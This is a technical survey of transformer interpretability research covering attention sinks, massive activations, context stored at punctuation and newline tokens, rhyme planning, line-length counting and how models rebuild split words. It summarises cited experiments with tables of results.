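If this explanation is right, a model with another way to switch off its heads shouldn't need a sink. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters, some of them with gated attention, which adds a step that can reduce a head's output to almost zero. They measured the sink rate, the share of heads across all layers that give a position more than 30% of their attention. The first position's sink rate was 54.1% in the standard model and 0.5% in the gated one. The gated model also did slightly better on six benchmarks, averaging 54.6% against 52.3%.

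A third model reserved some dimensions of the residual stream for the first position and kept them at zero everywhere else. Its sink rate rose to 71.3%, and it also scored 54.6%. These results suggest that a network needs a way to keep heads inactive, and that a sink is one of several ways to do so.

Barbero and colleagues (2025) look at the same behaviour across the whole network. Each attention step mixes information between positions, and if every head did this in every layer, the vectors at different positions would become increasingly alike. They argue that the sink limits this over-mixing. This fits the idea of an inactive head, because a head that attends mainly to the first position adds little from the other tokens.

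### Massive activations

The residual stream at a sink often contains a few enormous values, which researchers call massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, use a definition from earlier work by Sun and colleagues. A model has massive activations if its largest internal value is above 100 in size and at least 1,000 times the median:

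```
max|h| > 100    and    max|h| ≥ 1000 · median|h|
```

These values occur in a few fixed dimensions and at a few positions. In many models they appear within the first layers, stay nearly constant through the middle layers and shrink near the end.

Such values can produce a sink because models rescale each vector before the attention step. Take a vector with 4,096 entries, of which one is 1,000 and the rest are about 1 in size. The usual rescaling divides every entry by the root mean square, here about 15.7, so the large entry becomes about 64 and the others shrink to about 0.06. If two such vectors share the same large entry, they point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.996, even if their other entries are unrelated. The key and value at that position are therefore nearly the same for every text, so heads can learn to give that key a high score.

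Owen and colleagues tested whether models depend on these values by setting them to zero, or to their average over other texts, in the layer where they first appeared. The table shows perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text, so lower is better.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
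| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing the values with their averages works as well as keeping the originals, so the values contain almost no information about the particular text. Llama and Mistral stop working without these values, but Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4 hardly change. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models depend on them. One model, OLMo 2 7B, had none under this definition.

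Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but one can exist without the other. Owen and colleagues trained a billion-parameter Llama-type model in which a squashing function replaced the rescaling step. Its largest internal value was 47, compared with 1,416 in the ordinary version. Attention still gathered at particular tokens, though less strongly, so rescaling can't be the whole explanation for sinks.

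### The token or the position?

In normal use, the start token is always in the first position, so an ordinary attention map can't show whether the token or the position produces the sink. The first position is also the only one where a token can attend to nothing but itself, because no tokens come before it.

Barbero and colleagues trained a model on sequences that all began with the same start token. Its sink metric was about 91% with the token in place, but the sink disappeared when they ran the trained model without the token. This suggests that the token causes the sink.

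Kiya and colleagues swapped the start token with the token in position 16 to separate the effect of the token from the effect of its position. They used 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each. The table gives sink rates in per cent, and its "no start token" column comes from a separate test with the same models.

| Model | First position, normal | First position, no start token | First position, start token moved | Position 16, start token moved |
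|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 43.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 98.3 | 3.4 | 16.8 | 63.8 |

The moved start token became a sink in all three models. In the two Llama models, the first position also remained a strong sink when it held an ordinary word. A model can have two sinks at once, since each head can give more than 30% of its attention to both. In Mistral, the sink depends mostly on the start token.

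Qwen2 7B and Pythia 1B, whose tokenisers add no start token, had sink rates of 81.7% and 73.4% at the first position. To find out what makes the position special, Kiya and colleagues first changed how the model encodes the position of the first token's key. This barely affected the sink in the models that had one. They then forced the token in position 16 to attend only to itself, as the first token must. The sink rate there rose from nearly zero to 84.0% in Llama 2, 74.2% in Llama 3.2, 50.9% in Qwen2 and 47.0% in Pythia. In Mistral it rose from 3.7% to 15.1%. Making this change in only three early layers produced at least 90% of the effect, while making it only in middle or late layers had almost no effect.

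Kiya and colleagues propose that massive activations appear at the first position because of a lack of mixing. The attention output there comes from a single value vector, while later positions average several different ones. The researchers tested this with sequences that repeat one token, such as "home home home", where every token has the same value vector and averaging changes nothing. In Llama 3.2, massive activations then appeared at every position. Inserting a different token, such as "cat", removed them from the positions after it. The result was similar in Llama 2 and Qwen2 but weaker in Mistral, and in Pythia the sink rate stayed close to zero.

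### From an unmixed vector to a sink

Peng and colleagues, who count from zero and therefore write of "position zero", describe how a model could detect an unmixed vector. They assume that all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity a to a common direction, but otherwise point in random directions. If the attention weights are p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected squared length of the attention output c is:

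```
E‖c‖²  =  a² + (1 − a²) · Σ_j p_j²
```

If a² is 0.5, a position that attends only to itself gets 1. Attending equally to four positions gives 0.625, and attending equally to sixteen gives 0.53, because the random parts of the value vectors partly cancel out. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length of the attention output fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.73 at the fifth and 0.63 at the seventeenth. The feed-forward steps of the first two layers then turn the first position's unmixed vector into a very long one that points in nearly the same direction for every text.

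The second position had an output length of 0.82, so length alone would be a weak signal. Peng and colleagues also point to the steadier direction of an unmixed vector. They cite an experiment by Siquan Li and colleagues (2026), who could create sinks by increasing the variance of a token's attention output but not by lengthening the token's whole vector.

This explanation predicts that a missing start token should matter only until the model has built its sink. Peng and colleagues confirmed this for Llama by measuring the sink rate with the first two layers left out:

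| Model | Start token | All layers | From the third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 93.7% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Yes | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | No | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's behaviour to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. In a long training text, the first position soon falls outside the window, which would make a sink there less useful. But the start token occupies that position and falls outside the window too, so this doesn't explain why the model came to depend on the token instead. Peng and colleagues leave a detailed investigation to later work.

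They also repeated the first token up to eight times and measured the loss on the text that followed. In one version they repeated the start token, and in the other they removed it and repeated the first ordinary token.

| Model | Repeated token | Once | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Start token | 2.66 | 2.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | First ordinary token | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Start token | 3.22 | 3.92 |
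| Llama 3.2 1B | First ordinary token | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Start token | 2.44 | 2.91 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | First ordinary token | 2.39 | 2.44 |

Repeating the start token did more harm than repeating a word in every model. Peng and colleagues conclude that a sink based on position is more stable than one that depends on the start token's embedding. This evidence is indirect, because repeated words occur in ordinary text, while a run of eight start tokens probably never occurred in training. Doubling the start token raised the loss of Llama 3.1 8B only from 2.66 to 2.68, which suggests that doing so by accident does little harm.

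Owen and colleagues found that Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B also depend on the start token. These models had massive activations on a short test input ("Summer is warm. Winter is cold") only when it began with the token. Three Gemma 3 models had massive activations either way, but the activations were much smaller without the token. These results are about massive activations, which the squashing experiment showed are not a reliable measure of attention.

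These results suggest that a model can form a sink in two ways. It can learn to detect that the first position attends only to itself, which works without a start token. It can also use the start token, whose embedding is the same every time. Llama has learned both, while Mistral and Barbero's model rely mainly on the token. Training with a start token therefore doesn't determine which of these a model learns, and nobody has yet shown what does.

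A start token may just make the sink easier to learn. Peng and colleagues trained two more models, one with a start token and one without. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36.3% with the start token and 10.3% without it. After 100 billion, it was 76.6% with the start token and 79.9% without it, and the two models did about equally well on benchmarks. All the models in these experiments are fairly small, and most date from 2024 or earlier. Kiya and colleagues mention two newer designs meant to reduce sinks, gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next, and the findings may not apply to these.

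### What the first position does to measurements

One position with a massive activation can dominate a calculation over the whole text. Suppose a text has 64 positions, each with a vector of 4,096 entries. Every entry is about 1 in size except for one at the first position, which is 1,000. The average across positions in that entry's dimension is then about 16.6 instead of 1, and the first position accounts for about 80% of the total squared length of the 64 vectors.

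This matters for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because their training usually minimises the squared difference between each vector and its reconstruction. In this example, an SAE could lower its error most by reconstructing the first position's vector, which is almost the same in every text. Leaving the first position out of the training data avoids the problem, but the SAE's features then have no tested meaning there, and anyone who uses the SAE has to skip that position too. Researchers who use methods that average over a whole passage also have to decide whether to include the first position.

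Very large values can also exceed the largest number a format can store. In Gemma 3, some were above 65,536, roughly the limit of a common 16-bit format, and became infinite, so Owen and colleagues ran these models in a 32-bit format.

In an attention map, a sink appears as a bright column on the left. A large weight there doesn't mean the prediction depends on something in the prompt. The start token attends only to itself, so its vector contains nothing about the text after it. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) instead let the start token attend to the whole prompt in one layer. The sink became weaker, and more attention went to tokens with content. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also processes images, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 78.6%.

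Without a start token, the attention map is easier to misread, because the heavily weighted first position holds a real word. If a prompt begins with "Mary", a large weight there could mean either that the head uses the name or that the head is inactive. To distinguish these, a researcher can put a different word first and see whether the weight stays on the first position, or look at the size of the value vector as well as the weight.

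The same problem affects experiments on single tokens. If a researcher gives Llama only the token "127", the number is in the first position, where massive activations may hide most of what the model represents about it. A start token in front moves the number to the second position, where its vector is much more typical.

Leaving out a start token the model expects can also change the results. Without it, the loss of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.66 to 2.79, and all the Gemma models that Owen and colleagues tested got worse at predicting text. But checking the loss isn't enough, because Mistral's loss was slightly lower without the start token even though its attention sink had almost vanished. Anyone studying its attention without the token would therefore describe a pattern Mistral doesn't normally produce.

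### What TransformerLens does by default

TransformerLens is an open-source library for reading and changing a model's internal vectors. According to its documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the library normally adds a start token to any text it encodes, even for models trained without one. The reason given is that attention heads often use the first position as a "resting position" and so lose information from the token there. The page reports better results with the extra token but gives no figures.

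Users can override the default for a single call or when they load a model, and some models, such as BLOOM, have their own setting. The setting applies only to text input, and the library leaves supplied token ids unchanged. For Pythia, the default adds a start token, whereas Kiya and colleagues used none in their experiments. Either choice is acceptable, but researchers need to state which one they used.

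The newer interface, TransformerBridge, keeps this default (TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*). As of May 2026, the library's source code loads most tokenisers, except those for OLMo, Qwen3 and Phi, in a mode that adds the start token automatically (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, 2026). This mode matters because some tokenisers, including Llama's, can split the text differently when a user types the start token by hand (TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*).

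The default causes errors when a researcher encodes only part of a prompt. To find the position of "John" in "Mary paid John", she might encode "Mary paid" separately and count its tokens. That count includes a start token, which is correct if the full prompt has one too. But if she encodes " John" separately and joins the ids to the rest, she puts a second start token in the middle of the sentence. In Kiya and colleagues' experiment, a start token in the middle of a text became a sink, so this mistake would add a sink as well as shift the later positions by one. The notes in the source code include advice to switch the default off for fragments.

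## What punctuation and newline tokens carry

A comma's row in the embedding table contains nothing about the text around it, but each attention step can add information from earlier positions to the comma's vector. Later positions can then attend to the comma and retrieve that information.

Suppose a story contains the words "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible" and ends a few sentences later with "John feels very". To predict "nervous", the model needs John's opinion of parties, which can reach the last token in two ways:

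```
directly:       hates, parties  →  very
via the comma:  hates, parties  →  comma  →  very
```

The route via the comma takes at least two attention steps in different layers. The comma is a convenient place to store the information because the phrase is complete there. At "hates", the object of the verb hasn't appeared yet, and at "parties" the phrase could still continue ("parties with strangers").

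### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. In their stories, one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. Each story ends with one of the two names followed by "feels very", and the score is the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous". They used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they tested that could do the task.

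They used activation patching to replace "John hates parties," with "John loves parties," in full or in part. The model could have attended less to a patched comma, so they kept all attention weights from the original run and patched only the value vectors.

| Patched positions | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The phrases and their commas | −75% |
| The phrases without the commas | −38% |
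| Only the commas | −37% |

About half of the effect therefore went through the commas, although a comma has no positive or negative meaning.

In another version, the phrases ended in full stops, and Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences after them, for example about the colour of John's hat. They divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them:

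| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Full stop relative to phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 extra tokens, the full stops mattered slightly more than the phrases. Tigges and colleagues suggest that such storage may become more important in longer texts. However, 22 tokens is a short distance, and the ratio doesn't show whether the full stops' effect grew or the phrases' effect shrank.

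They also tested the model on real one-sentence film reviews, using only those that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Sentiment corresponds roughly to one direction in the model's vectors, so they could remove it without changing the rest of each vector. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half as much, even though they had not selected reviews whose commas followed an emotional phrase. Removing random directions at every token changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

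This also happens at words. GPT-2 gathered the sentiment of a short review at the word "movie" in the sentence that followed. In the party stories, some of the sentiment also passed through the repeated name near the end.

### Recovering the earlier text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text can be recovered from a single token. They combine the token's vectors from all layers into one vector e and give it to a copy of the model, which they train to reproduce everything before that token. The score for the token at position i is

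```
C_i  =  − log P( w_1, …, w_(i−1) | e_i )
```

where the w's are the earlier tokens. A low score means that the copy can reconstruct them well. On Wikipedia text, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, while nouns had some of the highest.

This may be because the vector at a noun has to represent the noun itself, which leaves less room for the context. But the score only measures what a specially trained decoder can recover, and the original model may never use that information.

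To test whether such tokens matter, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted them from the text of two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. BABILong-4k hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. They deleted either all punctuation or all stop words, which are common words such as "the", "and" or "in". In another version, they asked GPT-4o to delete only those stop words and punctuation marks that the meaning didn't depend on. These are the accuracies in per cent:

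| Benchmark | Model | Original | No punctuation | No stop words | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 39.2 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 40.3 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
| BABILong-4k | Llama 3.2 3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 38.7 |
| BABILong-4k | Mistral 7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 31.2 |
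| BABILong-4k | Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| BABILong-4k | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 30.8 |

Deleting the punctuation lowered scores by about one point on MMLU, but by three to five points on BABILong-4k. This fits the idea that stored context matters more in long texts.

However, a deletion removes more than a stored vector. It makes the text ungrammatical and can change its meaning, since "in the box" and "on the box" become the same. Using GPT-4o to choose the deletions only partly solves this, because its instructions allowed it to delete the least important words even where deleting all of them would have changed the meaning, and the result is still unusual English. For Mistral and Qwen on BABILong-4k, these careful deletions did slightly more harm than deleting every stop word and punctuation mark, which storage alone wouldn't explain. The experiment also didn't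 test deleting an equal number of other words.

A better design leaves the text unchanged and alters only the vectors. In the film reviews, Tigges and colleagues replaced the vector at every comma with the average comma vector at that layer. The text stayed grammatical, but the comma vectors no longer carried information specific to the review, and accuracy fell by 19 points. This is much stronger evidence that commas store information than the deletions were, although it covers only one task and one model.

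### Different models, different results

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) asked whether punctuation is necessary or sufficient for a correct answer. They trained GPT-2 and two small models from the DeepSeek and Gemma families to answer logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. They then changed the output of one layer at a time:

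- To test necessity, they set the vectors at the full stops and the question mark to zero. If accuracy collapses, the model needs these vectors at that layer.
- To test sufficiency, they kept only those vectors and set all others to zero. If accuracy stays high, these vectors contain everything the model still needs.

| Model | Layers where punctuation is both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
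| GPT-2 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion parameters | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | None |

In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers, but the model could also do without it there.

The figure for GPT-2 probably overstates how much punctuation stores. The question mark ends the prompt, and a model normally produces its answer from the last position, so most of the information has to reach that position by the late layers, whatever the token is. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the marks separately in GPT-2, the question mark was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers, while the full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five.

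Vectors of zeros are also a problem, because they don't occur in normal runs. The experiments on massive activations showed that setting a few values to zero can ruin a model even if those values hold nothing specific to the text. If a full stop acts as an attention sink, zeroing its vector could do damage for that reason alone. One GPT-2 result also looks like a side effect of the method. In one layer, the model did well when it had only the question mark's vector, but badly when it also had the vectors of all the words.

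Chauhan and colleagues' other test avoids both problems. They copied the vector at the first full stop of one prompt ("Ben is purple.") into another ("Dave is nice."), then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In GPT-2, the share of answers that matched the inserted information peaked in the layer they number 4. In the DeepSeek model, it jumped from about 20% to about 60% in that layer and then fell back. When they swapped the words of the first sentence instead, the swap worked in the early layers and stopped working at about the same point. This suggests the information moves from the words to the full stop in these layers. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect.

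The three models differ in size, architecture and training, so the comparison can't show why Gemma is different. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the length of text each model can process, or that Gemma learned from the outputs of a larger model. Some models store information at punctuation, but a result from GPT-2 can't be assumed to hold for others.

### Rhymes at the line break

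A newline may also hold information about text that the model hasn't written yet. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline between the two lines.

The researchers then suppressed these features and added one for a different word, "green". This changed the end of the second line, but only when they did it at the newline. It also changed the words leading up to the end, so the model was evidently preparing for the rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, this method made the line end in the new word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

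*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) looked for the same thing in 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the vector at the newline. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first token of the new line. In ordinary text, probes could predict almost nothing eight tokens ahead, which is about the distance to the rhyme.

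They also patched the vectors, using pairs of first lines that differ in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". If the model uses the newline's vector, copying it from the "fear" prompt should make the second line rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often this worked when they patched all layers at once, with 20 attempts for each of five pairs:

| Model | Patched at the last word of the line | Patched at the newline |
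|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could decode the rhyme from the newline token in several of these models, but only Gemma 3 27B used that information. The others relied on the last word of the first line. In those models, the probes may have succeeded only because the newline attends to the rhyme word and picks up information that no later step uses.

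In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word stops working around layer 30, where patching the newline begins to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they patched only the route from the rhyme word through these heads to the newline, 57% of the lines had the new rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the newline's whole vector in the best layer. These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference from the other models is large.

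Qwen 3 and Llama 3 treat the comma and newline at the end of a line as one token, while Gemma 3 treats them as two. A separate newline token can't be enough to produce the effect, since the smaller Gemma models also have one but don't use it. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the comma had almost no effect.

Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme as a success, so their result shows that the newline holds the required sound, not that the model has already chosen a word. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test for planning, in which the same representation has to cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a plan to write "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a". By this standard, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

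### Counting characters from tokens

Many texts, such as old emails, have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline when the next word won't fit. This seems to require counting characters, but the model receives only token ids, which don't indicate how long each token is. In another Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually broke the lines in the right places.

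In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide. The current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the model should write a newline. It does this in five steps.

1. **The length of each token.** The rows of the embedding table contain information about the number of characters in each token, which the model must have learned in training.

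2. **The number of characters so far.** Several attention heads in the first layer use the last newline as a starting point. Each head attends to the newline for the first few tokens of the line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. Suppose a head attends only to the newline for 6 tokens and can then spread its attention over 10. At an average of four characters per token, full attention to the newline suggests a count of about 24, while no attention to it suggests at least 16 tokens, or about 64 characters. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five heads with different ranges together give a good estimate of the count (R² = 0.93, where 1 is perfect), and the heads of the next layer improve it to 0.97.

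3. **The width of the line.** At each newline, the model counts the characters since the previous one in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues found this width only at the newline tokens, so later positions have to get it from there.

4. **The space left.** Other attention heads compare the count at the current token with the width stored at the newline. For a count i and a width w, the attention score is highest when

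   ```
   w − i  ≈  offset
   ```

   where each head has its own offset. In the example, w − i is 50 − 42 = 8, so a head with an offset near 8 attends strongly to the newline. One head alone can't measure the space reliably. The output of one of them, for example, was almost the same for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets can distinguish these cases.

5. **The decision.** Near the end of the network, the model combines the space left with the length of the word it is about to write. Ten characters don't fit into eight, so the newline becomes more probable and "aluminum" less so.

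The comparison in step 4 depends on the model representing the counts from 1 to 150 along a winding curve in about six dimensions. A head can rotate this curve so that a count of 42 lines up with a width of 50, and the attention score then peaks at the right distance. If the count were a single value that grew with each character, the score would multiply it by the width and keep rising along the line. The curve also keeps neighbouring counts apart without requiring very long vectors for the higher ones. It resembles the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers in addition problems.

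Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by changing the vectors while keeping the text the same. Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline, but hardly affected its predictions of other tokens. When they replaced the part of the vector that represents 42 characters with the average for another count, the model's decision about the line break changed accordingly, so the model uses the count.

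Gurnee and colleagues could also mislead the model by changing the text. The symbols `@@` occur in listings of changes to program files, where a line count may have to start after them. When they inserted `@@` into the example without changing the length of the line, heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to `@@`, and the newline became much less probable. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Most of the pairs that strongly disrupted the prediction were related to code or delimiters, such as `}}` and `||`.

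It is still unknown how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. The detailed account also covers only one model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking task with open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model does.

### Brackets and newlines in code

No published study appears to have shown that brackets or newlines in code store context in this way. The experiments on storage used stories, reviews, logic puzzles and Wikipedia text, and Ma and Rui list code completion among the tasks that still need testing. The closest evidence is the effect of `@@`, which the heads seem to have learned from code, but that test used prose and concerned line length, not the content of a program.

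A newline in Python could plausibly hold the depth of indentation, and a closing bracket could plausibly hold the names of a function's arguments. To test the second idea, a researcher could take two functions that begin with `def area(width):` and `def area(height):`, copy the vector at the end of the first line from one run to the other, and see whether the next line uses the other name. The two names should have the same number of tokens. A probe alone wouldn't be enough, as the rhyme experiments showed. In cl100k, the closing bracket, colon and newline can form a single token, in which case the test couldn't show which of them held the name.

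## How models rebuild words from their pieces

Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into `␣n · ort · he · astern`. None of these pieces means "north" or "east", but the model can still handle the word because its early layers combine the pieces into one representation. Researchers call this detokenisation, a term Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 after finding early-layer neurons that respond to the last token of a longer word or name.

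A model normally combines a word's pieces at the last piece, the first position with access to the whole word. When "northeastern" ends with the piece "astern", the vector at that position starts as the embedding of "astern", but after a few layers it often represents "northeastern". A display that labels this vector "astern" is therefore misleading in most layers.

### Reading a word out of a vector

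In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for whole words in the vectors of four models. The figures here are for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

In one experiment, researchers took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with every row of the embedding table. They counted a word as recovered if the closest row was the one for the original word. The recovery rate was high from layer 8, peaked above 80% in layer 15 and then fell, possibly because the vector increasingly represents the next token. In total, 93.2% of the words were recovered in at least one layer.

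A word like "unhappiness", which the tokeniser splits into `un · h · appiness`, has no row of its own. Kaplan and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to test whether the model rebuilds such words. They gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced the vector at X with the vector from the word's last piece. If the model wrote out "unhappiness", the vector must have contained the word. The model wrote out the correct word for 64% of words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% in at least one layer.

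The remaining 22.6% of words may be missing from what the paper calls the model's inner lexicon, the set of words it recognises beyond its tokeniser's vocabulary. Or the model may have represented some of them in a form it couldn't use as input. The two methods' results peak at different depths, so neither shows exactly when a word is complete.

Frequent combinations of tokens could produce similar results even if the model had no representation of words. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words. A simple classifier distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the last piece's vector, but only 61% using the vector of the piece before it. The signal it uses therefore seems to depend on the word being complete.

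They also tested whether the feed-forward steps supply the word. For words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", they removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, at about 5% of layers. Recovery fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. This result is partly built into the test, because they used the same kind of readout to choose which outputs to remove and to measure recovery.

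A second test avoids that problem by scoring the model's answers. The model had to name the capitals of countries whose names the researchers had split in two. It got 88% right with no outputs removed, 74% after the researchers removed random outputs and 41% after they removed the outputs that matched the country's name. The model evidently uses the rebuilt word to find the answer.

The rebuilt vectors can replace the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues turned these vectors into new vocabulary entries, which shortened texts by 10.5% to 14.5% with little loss of accuracy. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) extends this method, using the observation that models rebuild intermediate pieces before the full word. It reports the clearest savings for languages with little training data and non-Latin scripts, where tokenisers tend to split words into many pieces.

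### From "po" and "or" to "poor"

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process through individual parts of Llama 2 7B. They took 8,933 English words that have a single token and also ran each one in artificially split form. The single token provides a reference for what the pieces should become:

```
canonicity = cos( h_split , h_whole )
```

Here h_split is the vector at the last piece and h_whole is the vector at the intact word, both from layer 30. The paper numbers layers from 0, so layer 30 is the second to last and layer 1 is the second. A canonicity near 1 means the model has rebuilt the word.

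The word "poor", split into `␣po · or`, has a canonicity of 0.91. The steps below describe how a two-piece word like this typically develops:

1. At the input, the vector at `or` is just that token's embedding. It would be the same in `␣err · or`.
2. In layer 0, nothing that helps to identify the word has reached `or` from `␣po`.
3. In layer 1, attention copies a signal from `␣po` to the position of `or`. Three of the layer's attention heads do most of this.
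4. The feed-forward step of layer 1, which the paper calls the MLP, combines the signal with the information already at `or`.
5. The next layers strengthen the result. After layer 2, the vector at `or` usually contains most of what the model needs to represent "poor".

To separate the roles of attention and the MLP, Busigin and Pinter paired splits that worked with splits that failed. In 6,409 pairs, the two words share their last piece, like "poor" (`␣po · or`) and "error" (`␣err · or`, canonicity 0.48). Anything that distinguishes the words at that position must come from the first piece through attention. In another 6,254 pairs, the words share their first piece, like "folder" (`fo · lder`, 0.94) and "food" (`fo · od`, 0.51). Attention then brings nearly the same signal to both words, and the difference comes from the last piece.

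They then copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. For "error", the question is whether the vector in layer 30 now resembles "poor". The score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

| Patched output | Words share the last piece | Words share the first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| MLP, layer 1 | Below 53% (best MLP layer: 28%) | 53% |

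The same attention patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", so its effect is largely specific to rebuilding words. The patch also made the model more likely to predict the same next token after the failed split as after the intact source word, raising the rate from 3.5% to 27.6% of cases. With a patch from an unrelated word, the rate was 3.9%.

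The attention signal's direction is only slightly closer to the whole word's embedding than the output of other heads is (average cosine similarity 0.053, compared with −0.01), so the signal does not yet represent the word. The MLP matters too, but it doesn't do everything in one step. When the researchers set its output in layer 1 to zero, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, still far above the failed splits.

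Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward (MLP) steps as retrieving a stored word, while Busigin and Pinter argue that they perform a continuous transformation. Busigin and Pinter's evidence is that canonicity rose smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength. But this scaling happens after any retrieval, so a stored word could produce the same smooth curve. Gradually varying the MLP's input would be a better test.

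### Splits that fail

A split that makes sense to a reader can be a bad one for the model. The split `␣ad · vanced` gives almost the same predictions as the intact word "advanced", but after `␣advance · d` the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". Similarly, `␣sh · own` has a canonicity of 0.96, while `␣show · n` has only 0.29.

A probe could already separate successful from failed splits at layer 2 of Llama 2, with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 in running text (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This comparison used only the best and worst fifths of the splits, so cases in between would be harder to classify.

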